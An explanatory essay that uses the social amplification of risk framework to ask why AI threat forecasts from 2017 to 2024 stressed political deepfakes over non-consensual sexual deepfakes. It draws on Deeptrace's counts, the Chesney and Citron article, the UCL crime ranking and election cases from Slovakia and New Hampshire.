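# Why AI threat forecasts dwelt on political deepfakes while intimate-image abuse spread

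## How society turns attention towards some risks and away from others

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. From 2018 on, experts and journalists warned mostly about the harm deepfakes could do to elections and heads of state. But most deepfakes then in circulation were sexual images of women, made without their consent. In 2019, the company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic. Risk researchers have had a theory about such mismatches since 1988, which tries to explain why societies grow alarmed at some dangers and stay calm about others that do as much damage or more.

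A political deepfake is meant to affect an election, a government or public opinion. A sexual deepfake shows a real person nude or in a sexual act without their consent. A fake nude of a candidate that circulates during a campaign is both. Sexual deepfakes are one form of intimate-image abuse, an older and wider category that covers making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic. It includes posting a real sexual photo of a former partner without consent, and running a classmate's holiday picture through a nudify tool, which is an app, website or chatbot feature that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a sexual deepfake.

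A threat forecast is a published judgement of which harms from a technology are likely or most serious. A threat model requires more, namely a structured account of who might cause harm, how, to whom, and what would stop them. Two analysts who fully agree on what the software can do will still write different threat models if one pictures the target as a president and the other as a fifteen-year-old girl. Forecasts and threat models both concern possible future harm, while realised harm has already happened to identifiable people.

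The word "risk" covers both political and intimate-image deepfakes. In *Risk Perception*, Webler defines a risk as the chance that a specific threat will cause a specific harm, and includes a person's reputation and a country's democracy among the things a threat can harm.

### The social amplification of risk

The theory now known as the social amplification of risk framework (SARF) began with disputes over nuclear waste. Kasperson, Emel and colleagues (1987), in *Radioactive wastes and the social amplification of risk*, asked why apparently small risks at proposed waste sites produced so much public concern. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, developed the question into a general framework. It holds that institutions, media and social groups amplify (strengthen) or attenuate (weaken) the signals that people receive about a danger, and that this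 has effects well beyond the direct harm.

The 1988 paper criticized the standard technical notion of risk, which multiplies the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand injuries equals the certainty of one injury, so society should be indifferent between them. But people also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it, whether the burden falls fairly and whether anyone is to blame. The paper treats some of these concerns as legitimate considerations that the calculation omits.

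The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident, the discovery of a polluted site or a report that people have been exposed to something harmful. People pick up signals from the event through direct experience or, far more often, through information from someone else. That information always contains more than facts. A message about a chemical leak may include a measurement, an inference from it (this is dangerous), a judgement against a standard (this exceeds the legal limit) and symbols such as "big business". Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful way to strengthen or weaken a message.

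Signals then pass through amplification stations, the people and organisations that receive them and pass them on. The paper's list includes scientists who assess the risk, agencies that manage it, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and colleagues. A station takes in only a fraction of the signals that reach it. It decodes them, draws conclusions using mental shortcuts, attaches values, compares its interpretation with those of its peers, and decides whether to tolerate the risk or act against it. It can change a signal both when receiving it and when passing it on.

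Public concern also influences which risks experts examine, as one of the paper's own cases shows. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. Americans were anxious at the time about chemicals in food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant source of exposure. The risk assessment had therefore narrowed the issue before any journalist reported on it, and politicians, reporters and the public heard from the start about tainted food and water but not about the air. Anyone who publishes a threat forecast is in the same position as the agency, because public concern can influence which risks they examine, and their choice affects which risks others hear about.

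Amplification happens in two stages. In the first, information about a risk spreads, and its effect depends on how much of it there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what associations its words carry. A large amount of coverage can amplify a risk even when the coverage is accurate, because repeated stories about one problem draw attention away from others. In the second stage, society responds. People interpret what they have heard using rules of thumb and their values, political groups take up the risk as a cause, and places and products become stigmatized. People also consider what an event suggests is coming, which the paper calls its signal value. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little public concern beyond the victims' families, because everyone thinks they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause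 a great deal of concern if people take it to mean that nobody is in control and that worse will follow.

Responses to a risk have ripple effects, including new laws, lawsuits, spending, lost sales and loss of trust. These can spread far beyond the original event. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter. Ripple effects can also spread from one technology to another. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes British workshops on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, where participants distrusted assurances of safety because they remembered hearing the same assurances about fracking for gas.

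Radiation is the standard example of amplification. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, observes that exposures technical experts rate as minor can still provoke strong concern and large economic effects, and identifies distrust of the institutions in charge as an important contributor. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania released so little radioactivity that the 1988 paper predicted no deaths. Yet it devastated the company that ran the plant, brought stricter regulation and hardened opposition to nuclear power. It may also have increased physical danger somewhat, because operators around the world began shutting down and restarting their reactors more often for safety checks, and those are the riskiest phases of operation.

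Attenuation is harder to see because it leaves less of a record. The 1988 paper's examples are indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which were all well documented as dangerous but drew little public interest at the time. In a later study of the American opioid epidemic, summarised in the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues, Cantor and others found that warning signs grew stronger in the years before 2011 while the public response stayed weak, and that this allowed the crisis to grow into a national emergency. Some attenuation is necessary, since nobody could get through a day while attending to every hazard in it, but it becomes a problem when it delays protection that people need.

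Newspapers and broadcasters dominated the 1988 scheme. Social media platforms now belong on the list of stations, but they fit awkwardly because their ranking software promotes some posts and demotes others. Stories that inspire fear, disgust or surprise spread further than others. The 2022 review raises the question of how "social" the amplification of risk still is when a platform's engineers decide so much of it.

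### Hidden hazards

Most research on the framework has dealt with amplification. Roger and Jeanne Kasperson took up the other half in the early 1990s, when they asked why some serious dangers escape notice until they have done great damage. They called these hidden hazards and distinguished five kinds:

- Global elusive hazards build up slowly and across borders, with long delays between cause and effect, so that no single government or community sees the whole.
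- Ideological hazards stay hidden because a society's own values play down the harm or exalt the benefits that come with it.
- Marginal hazards fall on people at the edges of a society or an economy, out of sight of those at its centre and often with few means of coping.
- Amplified hazards have secondary effects that ordinary risk assessment leaves out, and these grow before anyone steps in.
- Value-threatening hazards change institutions and ways of life faster than the institutions can adapt.

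"Marginal hazard" seems the obvious category for harm to people with little public voice. A teenager whose classmates share a fake nude of her has little means of drawing public attention to it, and strong reasons not to try. *When it comes to risk everyone needs to be heard*, an opinion piece in the magazine Ensia, makes a related complaint about risk policy in general. It argues that the people who regularly live with a risk, especially members of minorities, get little say in how governments regulate it.

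The marginal category is an imperfect fit, though, because women are half the population and some early victims of sexual deepfakes were film stars with lawyers and millions of followers. The ideological category may fit better. If editors and officials regard the sexual humiliation of women as a private misfortune, or as a regrettable by-product of free expression online, they can see the harm plainly and still not treat it as a risk. Political deepfakes, meanwhile, look like a value-threatening hazard, because they threaten people's general trust in recordings. The typology is useful for classifying both harms, but a scheme that can classify every harm does not by itself explain why political deepfakes got more attention than sexual ones.

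### Dread, novelty and ease of recall

Part of the explanation may be how individuals judge danger. *Public Responses to Technological Risks* (Freudenburg and Pastor, 1992) reviews the psychology. People tend to estimate how probable something is by how easily they can imagine it or recall an example, a shortcut called availability. This often works because common things are usually easy to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. News coverage can do this, since the media give disproportionate space to rare and dramatic dangers, and people's estimates of the leading causes of death follow the coverage. Salience bias is the broader term for giving a danger more weight because it is vivid, dramatic or easily recalled, whatever its expected harm.

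Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate many hazards on many qualities, and found that two groups of qualities largely shaped how risky a technology seemed. The first group is dread, and the second is how unknown the hazard seems. *Science, Society, and America's Nuclear Waste*, a teaching unit, lists the qualities in each group. Dreaded hazards are uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary, unfairly distributed and increasing, and they affect many people. Unknown hazards are new and hard to observe, their effects are delayed, and neither the people exposed nor the scientists understand them well.

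That list does not cleanly separate the two kinds of deepfake. A faked video of a president announcing a missile strike is new, potentially catastrophic and a danger to millions. But a sexual deepfake also has features on the list, since it is involuntary, very hard for its victim to control and very unfairly distributed. It differs in that it injures one person at a time and resembles older harms. Because pornography and sexual harassment were already familiar, a new way of producing them may have looked to many observers like the train wreck in the 1988 paper, sad but well understood, while the fake president may have looked like the first accident at a new type of reactor. This is an inference from the theory, not a measurement, and there are competing explanations for the gap.

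Psychology is also limited here because people can recall only the examples that some station has passed on to them. *The social amplification of risk*, a 1992 article by Renn and others, points out that studies of individuals leave out social and cultural differences and do not explain why people attend to certain features of a risk and ignore others.

### An experiment with chains of messages

Researchers can observe part of this process in the laboratory. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, and arranged them in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles, totaling about 1,500 words, on the dangers and advantages of a topic, then wrote a message for the next person. That person saw only the message and wrote another. Seven chains discussed nuclear energy, a high-dread topic, and seven discussed food additives,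 a low-dread topic. The researchers matched the two sets of articles for length, reading time and the density of positive and negative statements. At the sixth position, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person on one branch received only the previous message, while the sixth person on the other also received the original balanced articles.

The messages grew more negative as they passed from person to person. Across all positions, negative statements made up 74% of the content in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food chains. People who were given the original articles again wrote more accurately, distorting 20% of statements compared with 61% among those who were not. They also added far more new material. But seeing the articles again did not restore the balance. In the nuclear chains, the sixth person's message was more negative than the first person's with or without the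 articles, and the two branches did not differ reliably.

In Jagiello and Hills's study, messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall than messages about food additives. Negativity rose along the chain for nuclear energy by a statistically significant amount, but the rise for food additives was not significant. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity rises faster for dreaded topics, but their results support a weaker claim, because a direct comparison of the two rates found no significant difference. With seven chains per topic, the study had little power to find one. Readers' own sense of danger rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, by much the same amount for both topics. People who knew more about the subject beforehand changed their minds less.

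There is decent experimental evidence that messages shift towards danger as people retell them, and that new facts do not easily reverse the shift. This evidence applies only to amplification, because a researcher started every chain of retelling in the experiment by giving someone a set of articles. Attenuation happens largely because nobody starts passing the information on.

### The objection that nobody knows the true level of risk

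Calling a risk amplified seems to imply that somebody knows how much attention it deserves. The sociologists Arie Rip and Steve Rayner raised this objection in 1988, as soon as the framework appeared, and *It was like the Titanic*, a 2019 blog essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, restates it. A researcher can count how often people mention the Zika virus on Twitter, but the framework gives no way to tell how many mentions are too many. It is also unclear whether amplification means more attention to a risk or an increase in the risk itself. The ambiguity is worse for attenuation, since a risk that everyone ignores may be the most dangerous of all. The essay also argues that these labels are political, because calling a risk "amplified" discredits the people who worry about it, while calling one "attenuated" is a way of demanding that others worry more.

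The 1988 paper that introduced SARF already rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts. It suggested that amplification can correct technical assessments, because public alarm takes in harms they miss. Later defenders have conceded more. According to the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues, Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett proposed setting aside the question of who is right and studying how different groups interpret one another's reactions. The review presents SARF as a framework for organising evidence and suggesting hypotheses, not as a theory that predicts outcomes. Cantor and others likewise found in their opioid study that they could not use SARF to judge whether society's response had been appropriate.

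This reply defends the framework but limits what it can be used to claim. If SARF cannot say that a response was out of proportion, then "attenuated" only describes what happened to a signal and carries no blame. The 1988 paper also still partly relies on the baseline it rejected, because the puzzle it set out to solve concerns events that are minor "as assessed by technical experts", and expert assessments are an unreliable standard. Freudenburg and Pastor recall the US government's 1975 study of reactor safety, which concluded that the average citizen was more likely to die from a falling meteorite than from a nuclear power plant. When a later analyst compared the study's detailed estimates with operating experience, every value from experience fell outside the range that the study had given as 90% certain. Expert opinion is even harder to use as a baseline for deepfakes, because many of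 the loudest warnings came from experts, so there was no calm technical consensus to compare with the public's alarm.

### What would count as evidence

Comparing risks avoids some of this difficulty. We can ask whether political deepfakes got more worry per person harmed than sexual deepfakes made with the same technology in the same years, without knowing the correct amount of worry about political deepfakes. *Social amplification of risk*, an early test of the framework, took roughly this approach, comparing the physical consequences of 128 hazard events with their media coverage, public perceptions, and social and economic effects.

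A comparison of political deepfakes and intimate-image abuse should start with the harm each has done, including how many people were hurt, how badly and when. The attention each received can then be measured in forecasts, news stories, parliamentary hearings and research money, preferably over time. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes how Frewer, Miles and Marsh tracked attention to genetically modified food. They found that perceived risk rose with the volume of coverage and appeared to fall back with it, while people's view of the benefits stayed low for at least a year. However, coverage alone is weak evidence of public fear. *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found that members of the public weigh news reports against personal experience and other sources.

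Attention out of proportion to harm would not prove that anyone amplified the political risk. Some forecasters were warning of a tail risk, a very severe but unlikely outcome, and a few quiet years do not refute such a warning. The warnings may also have prompted precautions that worked. Stronger evidence of amplification would come from how the warnings were produced and reported. For instance, headlines might have left out the low odds that a report gave, or forecasts might have stayed the same even as successive elections provided a base rate, a record of how often such events had happened.

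Showing attenuation takes a different sort of evidence. One has to find a signal of the danger (a victim's complaint, a count of videos, a researcher's warning) and show that it reached a newspaper, a laboratory or a ministry, that the institution passed it on weakened or not at all, and that protection arrived later as a result. Showing that few people talked about sexual deepfakes is not enough, because if nobody knew of the danger, there was no signal to weaken. Harm figures also need caution. An incident database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, contains only what somebody reported, and many victims of intimate-image abuse tell no one. A low count may therefore be a result of attenuation rather than a sign that the harm was rare. The charge of attenuation fails, whatever the forecasts left out, if the press of 2018 gave sexual deepfakes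 as much room as political ones and legislators moved against both at the same speed.

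## What experts and journalists warned of between 2017 and 2020

Anyone who wrote about deepfakes in 2018 knew about the sexual ones, because they gave the technology its name. According to Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford, a forum for them opened on Reddit on 2 November 2017. Its members put the faces of actresses such as Gal Gadot and Maisie Williams onto existing pornographic clips, and the best known of them posted as "deepfakes". On 11 December the journalist Samantha Cole described his work in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* (Cole, 2017), written for Motherboard, the technology site of Vice. She began with a fake video of Gadot but also warned more broadly that it would soon be easy to fabricate believable footage of anyone doing or saying anything.

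By mid-January 2018, forum members had built FakeApp, a program that ran the face-swapping algorithm for people who could not run it themselves, as Vice later recounted. Users then moved from film stars to private people. Vice's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI-Assisted Porn* describes them sharing fakes of high-school girlfriends and others who did not know the videos existed. Reddit shut the forum about a month after FakeApp came out.

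Some early coverage treated the videos as a joke. The day after Cole's report, the rival site The Next Web published *AI creates fake celebrity porn for Redditors to fap to* (2017), whose headline presents them as a treat for Reddit users. Other outlets took the story seriously. National Public Radio interviewed Cole, and KQED, a Californian station, ran the story and compared it to the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*.

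### Forecasts that began with deception

The first large forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), came out two months after Cole's report. It drew on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, held before deepfakes had a name, with experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They sorted the dangers into digital, physical and political security and did not rank them. Under political security they imagined realistic videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks, personalised disinformation aimed at voters in swing districts, and automated surveillance of dissidents.

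Deepfakes appeared while the paper was being written, so a paragraph on them was added. The paragraph mentions "adult videos" but not the women in them. It notes that the Reddit forums clearly labelled the videos as fictitious, and treats the realism of some as an early sign that people would stop trusting what they see.

The remark about labels rests on the idea that deepfakes do harm by fooling people, so a labelled fake does little harm. But a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video suffers whether or not viewers believe it is real. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) describes philosophical work that locates the main wrong in making and circulating the images without consent. People who start from deception tend to see sexual deepfakes as a demonstration of the technology and to look for its victims in other uses.

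Brundage and colleagues held their workshop ten months before Cole's report, which is a reasonable defence of their forecast. Another reasonable defence is that forecasts are supposed to be about things that have not happened yet, but it is weaker than it seems because they said some of their scenarios were already occurring on a small scale and could grow. Their definition of malicious use also covered threats to individuals.

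Brundage and colleagues set out reasoning that would have predicted the spread of sexual deepfakes, but did not apply it to that threat. AI makes attacks easier to carry out, they argued, so more people can attack, more often, and against targets who were previously not worth the trouble. It also lets attackers stay anonymous and feel more distant from their victims. Their main example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message tailored to one person. The same argument explains how sexual deepfakes could go from a hobbyist's laborious forgery of an actress to something a teenager makes of a classmate in a minute.

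Two American law professors did much better a few months later. Chesney and Citron (2018), in *Deep Fakes*, set out to give the first full survey of the harms. Robert Chesney was a co-founder of the national security site Lawfare, and Danielle Citron had written for years about online stalking and sexual privacy. They did not poll anyone or rank the harms. Their July 2018 draft has two headings for harm to individuals and organisations, exploitation and sabotage, and nine for harm to society:

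- distorted democratic debate
- manipulated elections
- loss of trust in institutions
- deeper social divisions
- threats to public safety
- damage to diplomacy
- threats to national security
- damage to journalism
- the ease with which liars could dismiss genuine recordings as fake

Chesney and Citron covered harm to individuals first and gave about two pages to sexual deepfakes. They predicted that most victims would be female, as with online stalking and the sharing of real sexual images without consent. They cited a Reddit user who wanted to make a pornographic video of his ex-girlfriend, and a user of the chat service Discord who had made one of a girl from his high school using about 380 photos from her social media accounts. They expected victims to lose jobs and suffer lasting fear, and blackmailers to use fake images to extort real ones. They also wrote that some makers would want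 only to cause pain. These pages gave policymakers a usable threat model of sexual deepfakes in 2018, covering perpetrators, methods, motives and victims.

The introduction is a better guide than the number of headings to how much Chesney and Citron cared about each harm, since many readers of a long law article get no further. It opens with a doctored picture of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution. Chesney and Citron then ask the reader to imagine a fake video of an American soldier murdering an Afghan civilian, or of a candidate making an inflammatory statement the night before an election. They describe sexual deepfakes as where the technology started, with pornographers as "early adopters", and say that deepfakes will spread far beyond pornography, but the girl from the high school doesn't appear until page 17.

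One of their footnotes quotes a January 2018 tweet in which the writer Julian Sanchez made the same shift. He called the prospect of strangers swapping anyone's face into pornography "incredibly creepy", then said his first thought was about how much worse fake news would get.

### A bet on the first political deepfake

In June 2018 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that researchers were betting on whether, by the end of the year, someone would make a deepfake of a political candidate that got more than two million views before anyone debunked it. The winners would get drinks, Manhattans for those who bet yes and tropical tiki drinks for those who bet no. Climateer Invest's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018) reprints part of the article.

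Rebecca Crootof, a Yale law researcher who co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, bet that a political deepfake meeting the wager's terms would appear in 2018. A campaign anywhere in the world would count, according to the Wired article quoted in Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018). Tim Hwang, who ran an AI ethics programme at Harvard and MIT and had also attended the Oxford workshop, told IEEE Spectrum he was puzzled that nobody had used deepfakes this way yet, even though the technology existed and the motive seemed obvious. No video met the terms by the end of the year, so those who had bet no won their tiki drinks.

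Crootof's side lost the bet because no qualifying scandal occurred within six months, which was a short window. ISPR Presence News' *Presence and deepfake video* (2018) noted that even the people who bet against such a scandal thought it was only a matter of time. A Voice of America story from the same summer, republished in Democracy Chronicles' *High-Tech Fake Videos* (2018), attributed much the same view to experts and reported that lawmakers and intelligence officials feared for elections and national security. A year without a scandal can't disprove a prediction that one will happen eventually. The bet had a date and a threshold, which made it a better forecast than most of the warnings around it, and its result could have been the start of a base rate for later elections.

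Sexual deepfakes were already spreading widely, so nobody needed to bet on whether one would. As background to the bet, the IEEE Spectrum article reported that people were typically using amateur deepfakes for pornography and that Reddit and Twitter were trying to clamp down.

The terms of the bet also left out a case with political consequences. In 2018 someone made a sexual deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist, and it spread on Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp. Mahr describes it as retaliation for her outspoken activism. Few people believed the video was real, yet it brought her a great deal of sexual abuse and many rape threats meant to silence her. The video would not have counted because Ayyub was not running for office. More fundamentally, the bet measured success by how many people saw a fake before it was debunked, and debunking this one did not help her much.

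### Ranking crimes by how far they reach

The best-known ranking of the period came from University College London, which announced it in August 2020 under the headline *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat*. The ranking was based on a two-day workshop in February 2019 with 31 delegates, 14 from universities, 10 from government, defence and the police, and 7 from companies. The organisers' list of organisations included the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the British Retail Consortium, but no victims' group.

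The organisers first collected examples of possible AI crimes from research papers, news reports and even fiction. Delegates then worked in small groups, writing each crime on a sticky note and placing it on a grid shaped like a bell curve, which allowed only a few crimes at either extreme. They did this four times, once each for the harm a crime would do, the profit to the criminal, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat. The organisers averaged the groups' results and combined them:

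severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

Because the score is the smaller of the two sums, a crime ranks high only if it is both feasible and damaging.

Fake audio and video came top, a category that the Police Foundation's *AI enabled future crime* describes as audio and video impersonation. The researchers also warned that people would lose trust in recordings. The category was broad enough to include sexual deepfakes. The organisers had listed blackmail with deepfake video as an example of AI crime, and revenge and sexual gratification among the general motives for crime. But the examples that reached the public, in Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime*, were discrediting a public figure and extracting money from a couple by impersonating their son or daughter on a video call.

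The ranking of another crime, AI-assisted stalking, suggests why crimes that harm one person at a time ranked low. The Next Web's *Deepfakes are the most worrying AI crime, researchers warn* reports that delegates rated it a low concern although they thought it extremely harmful to victims. Five of the six top-ranked crimes either affected society broadly or could be automated at scale. Scale is a sensible criterion, but it is a mistake to assume that a crime with one victim cannot meet it. If software makes an offence very easy to commit, thousands of people can each commit it against somebody they know, and the total harm may be enormous even if no single event looks like a catastrophe.

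The organisers drew on news and fiction, and so let existing public concern influence which dangers the experts examined, as the US Environmental Protection Agency had when it assessed a fumigant in the 1980s. Newspapers then reported the experts' ranking as an independent judgement. The published scores don't show how much public concern changed the ranking, but the ranking and the press coverage should not count as two separate pieces of evidence.

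Tim Hwang, the researcher who had wondered where the political deepfakes were, published two assessments in 2020. He wrote the first, *Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020), for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. In July he followed it with *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In the second report, he examined how likely states and other propagandists were to adopt the technology for disinformation.

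A NATO communications centre was naturally interested in propaganda. The human rights organisation WITNESS, which helps people in dangerous places film abuses, depends on people believing video evidence. According to Knowable Magazine, it worked on the deepfake problem in June 2018 with First Draft, a group that supports journalists. Each of these organisations had a good reason to ask about deception, and as a result hardly anyone contributing to the forecasts had the job of asking about sexual abuse.

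### What Deeptrace counted

The 96% figure for pornography was already available when the UCL ranking and Hwang's assessments came out. It comes from *The State of Deepfakes*, which Henry Ajder and three colleagues at Deeptrace, a company that developed deepfake detection, published in October 2019. Gockel (2024), in *The Current State of Pornographic Deepfakes*, adds that actresses and female musicians made up 99% of the victims. The first website devoted to sexual deepfakes was registered in early 2018, and within a year and a half the top four such sites had more than 134 million views.

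The 134 million views were 67 times the threshold in the bet. The comparison is loose, since the bet required a single video to reach two million views, and the 134 million were spread across all the videos on four websites. But it does show that deepfakes already had a large audience while researchers were waiting for a deepfake of a candidate to attract one. The figure also bears on Brundage and colleagues' view that the crackdown by Reddit and other sites had probably slowed the spread of the tool, at least among less sophisticated users. The crackdown may have done so, but other forums soon took over.

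The 96% figure has become the standard evidence that forecasters focused on the wrong threat, but it does not fully support that conclusion because it covers only the videos that one company could find. Sexual deepfakes are easy to count because pornographic sites collect them and advertise them as deepfakes, while a successful political deepfake is one that nobody has identified. This difference would push the percentage up.

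A count of videos on the public web also leaves out still images, including those made by nudify tools such as DeepNude, and anything people send each other privately. The omission of private sharing probably explains part of the 99% figure for entertainers, because fakes of famous women were posted on public websites, while a fake of a classmate was more likely to be shared in a group chat. Cole's reporting and the examples in Chesney and Citron's article show that private people were already victims in early 2018.

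Deeptrace's 96% is also a share of videos and does not measure harm. Someone who feared a faked declaration of war could accept that figure and still argue that one such video would matter more than thousands of others. This is a coherent argument about tail risk, and Deeptrace's count does not refute it. But the count did establish how people mostly used the technology in 2019. A forecast published after October 2019 that left out intimate-image abuse omitted the main observed use.

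### How the press framed the problem

*Politics and porn*, a 2020 study by the Canadian researchers Chandell Gosse and Jacquelyn Burkell, found that journalists described four problems with deepfakes: they were too easy to make and distribute, created false beliefs, undermined politics, and were used to make sexual content without consent. Although the articles covered sexual deepfakes, they hardly ever mentioned misogyny, as Gockel reports, which left readers with little explanation of why the victims were women.

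In *Whose dystopia is it anyway?* (2021), Aya Yadlin-Segal and Yael Oppenheim studied journalism about deepfakes from several countries. They too found that journalists wrote about the abuse of women, along with the collapse of a shared political reality and the blurring of real and fake. Mahr cites both studies as evidence that news coverage often put misinformation and democracy ahead of sexual abuse.

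Both studies are close readings, so they show how journalists explained the problem better than they show how many stories each side of it received. The usual source on the amount of coverage is the legal scholar Rebecca Delfino, who wrote in 2019 that mainstream media discussed the risks of political deepfakes significantly more than those of pornographic ones. Delfino thought the concern about politics was justified, but argued that the imbalance also drew political attention and money towards political deepfakes. This is an informed judgement, made in arguing for new legislation. Together with the two studies, it makes it likely that coverage favoured political deepfakes, but it does not show by how much.

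### Who warned about sexual deepfakes

Some people had identified the danger before the technology arrived. In 2017, Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, and Erika Rackley argued that digitally altered sexual images belonged to the same category of abuse as stolen or leaked ones. On 25 April 2018, Adam Dodge and Erica Johnstone published an advisory through the non-profit Without My Consent, telling victims of domestic violence how abusive partners could use fake videos. Lancaster University's *Call for technology providers to take action on AI non-consensual 'deepfake pornography'* (2018) appeared a week later and put the responsibility on companies in its title. Citron's article with Chesney followed in July. In 2019, the law professors Mary Anne Franks and Ari Waldman warned that people could use sexual deepfakes deliberately to humiliate and harass.

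These warnings reached some wider audiences and had an effect. Reddit, Discord, Twitter and Pornhub all banned deepfakes, and Gockel notes that they moved faster than governments. The domestic violence advisory spread further than most documents of its kind. Chesney and Citron cited its case of the ex-girlfriend and the 380 photos, along with its figure of more than 100,000 users for the Reddit forum, in one of the first major legal articles on the subject. A few US states had passed laws by the end of 2019.

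Cole's original article reported that anyone could now make a believable fake video and that this was being done to women. People who worked on security repeated the first point and largely dropped the second. In the terms of the social amplification of risk framework, they amplified one part of the report and attenuated the other, because only the fact about technology was useful to their work on elections, intelligence and war.

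Brundage and colleagues, Chesney and Citron, and the researchers behind the bet all knew about sexual deepfakes, and Chesney and Citron described the harm in detail. The subject received too little emphasis, but it was not ignored, and a reader of the technology press could have followed it from the first week. Meanwhile the tools kept getting easier to use. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that a year after Cole's discovery, sexual deepfakes had spread far beyond Reddit, and that easily accessible apps could "strip" the clothes off any woman in a photograph.

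## Election deepfakes in 2024 and 2026

People who warned about political deepfakes usually predicted that somebody would make them, that voters would believe them, and that they would change who won. The 2018 bet was only about whether a deepfake of a candidate would spread widely before anyone debunked it, and none did that year. 2024 was a much bigger test because countries with about half of the world's population held national elections, and by then anyone with a phone could use an image or voice generator.

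### Predictions for 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he was worried about how well AI models could persuade and manipulate people, with a presidential election due the next year. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, above extreme weather and war. The Forum added that AI was amplifying distorted information that could destabilise societies. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, later recalled that other experts had warned specifically of deepfakes showing candidates saying or doing things they had not.

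These predictions are harder to check than the 2018 bet. The Forum's category covers all false information, whether or not it was made with AI, and the survey included no threshold for judging whether the experts were right. Altman gave no probability.

By contrast, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued when Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023 that it would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation, as they recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reasoned that the hard part of an influence campaign had always been getting false content in front of people who would believe it, not producing it, and that AI did not make reaching those people easier. They also pointed to earlier false alarms. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 partly for fear of misinformation, and similar warnings before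 the 2020 US election did not come true.

### Slovakia and New Hampshire

The most plausible case of a deepfake swinging an election came just before 2024, in Slovakia. Two days before the vote on 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both said the conversation had never happened, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. But the recording came out during the legally required quiet period, which made it harder for the media and politicians to respond. Šimečka's party won about 18% of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's Smer, which won about 23%.

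Some journalists called the Slovak election the first swung by a deepfake. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik disputed this in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), arguing that many Slovak voters were already receptive to pro-Russian disinformation and that influential politicians had helped to spread the recording. The five-point margin cannot establish whether the recording had a large effect, a small one or none, because vote totals do not show who heard it or whose mind it changed. The case does show that a fake would be most dangerous in a close race, when the accusation is believable and there is no time to answer it.

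The best-known American case was far less plausible than the Slovak recording. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters got phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. Biden won easily, even though supporters had to write in his name. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible for the calls, $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording, and that the trick worked only on people who believed the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote.

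Kramer said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, and that for about $500 he had got roughly $5 million worth of media coverage and regulatory action. Whatever his real motive, his account fits social amplification. The incident did little known direct harm but had large indirect effects, including headlines around the world, enforcement action and new rules.

Four campaigns that used AI openly got wide press coverage but failed. According to the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, three presidential candidates (Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.) offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, and Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic robocaller.

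### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

Single cases like these are a poor guide to the whole year, so Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries in the WIRED AI Elections Project, in which journalists tracked known uses of AI to create political content during the 2024 elections worldwide. For each entry, they worked out what the AI was used for and whether its user meant to deceive anyone. For the deceptive entries, they estimated what it would have cost to make something similar by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor.

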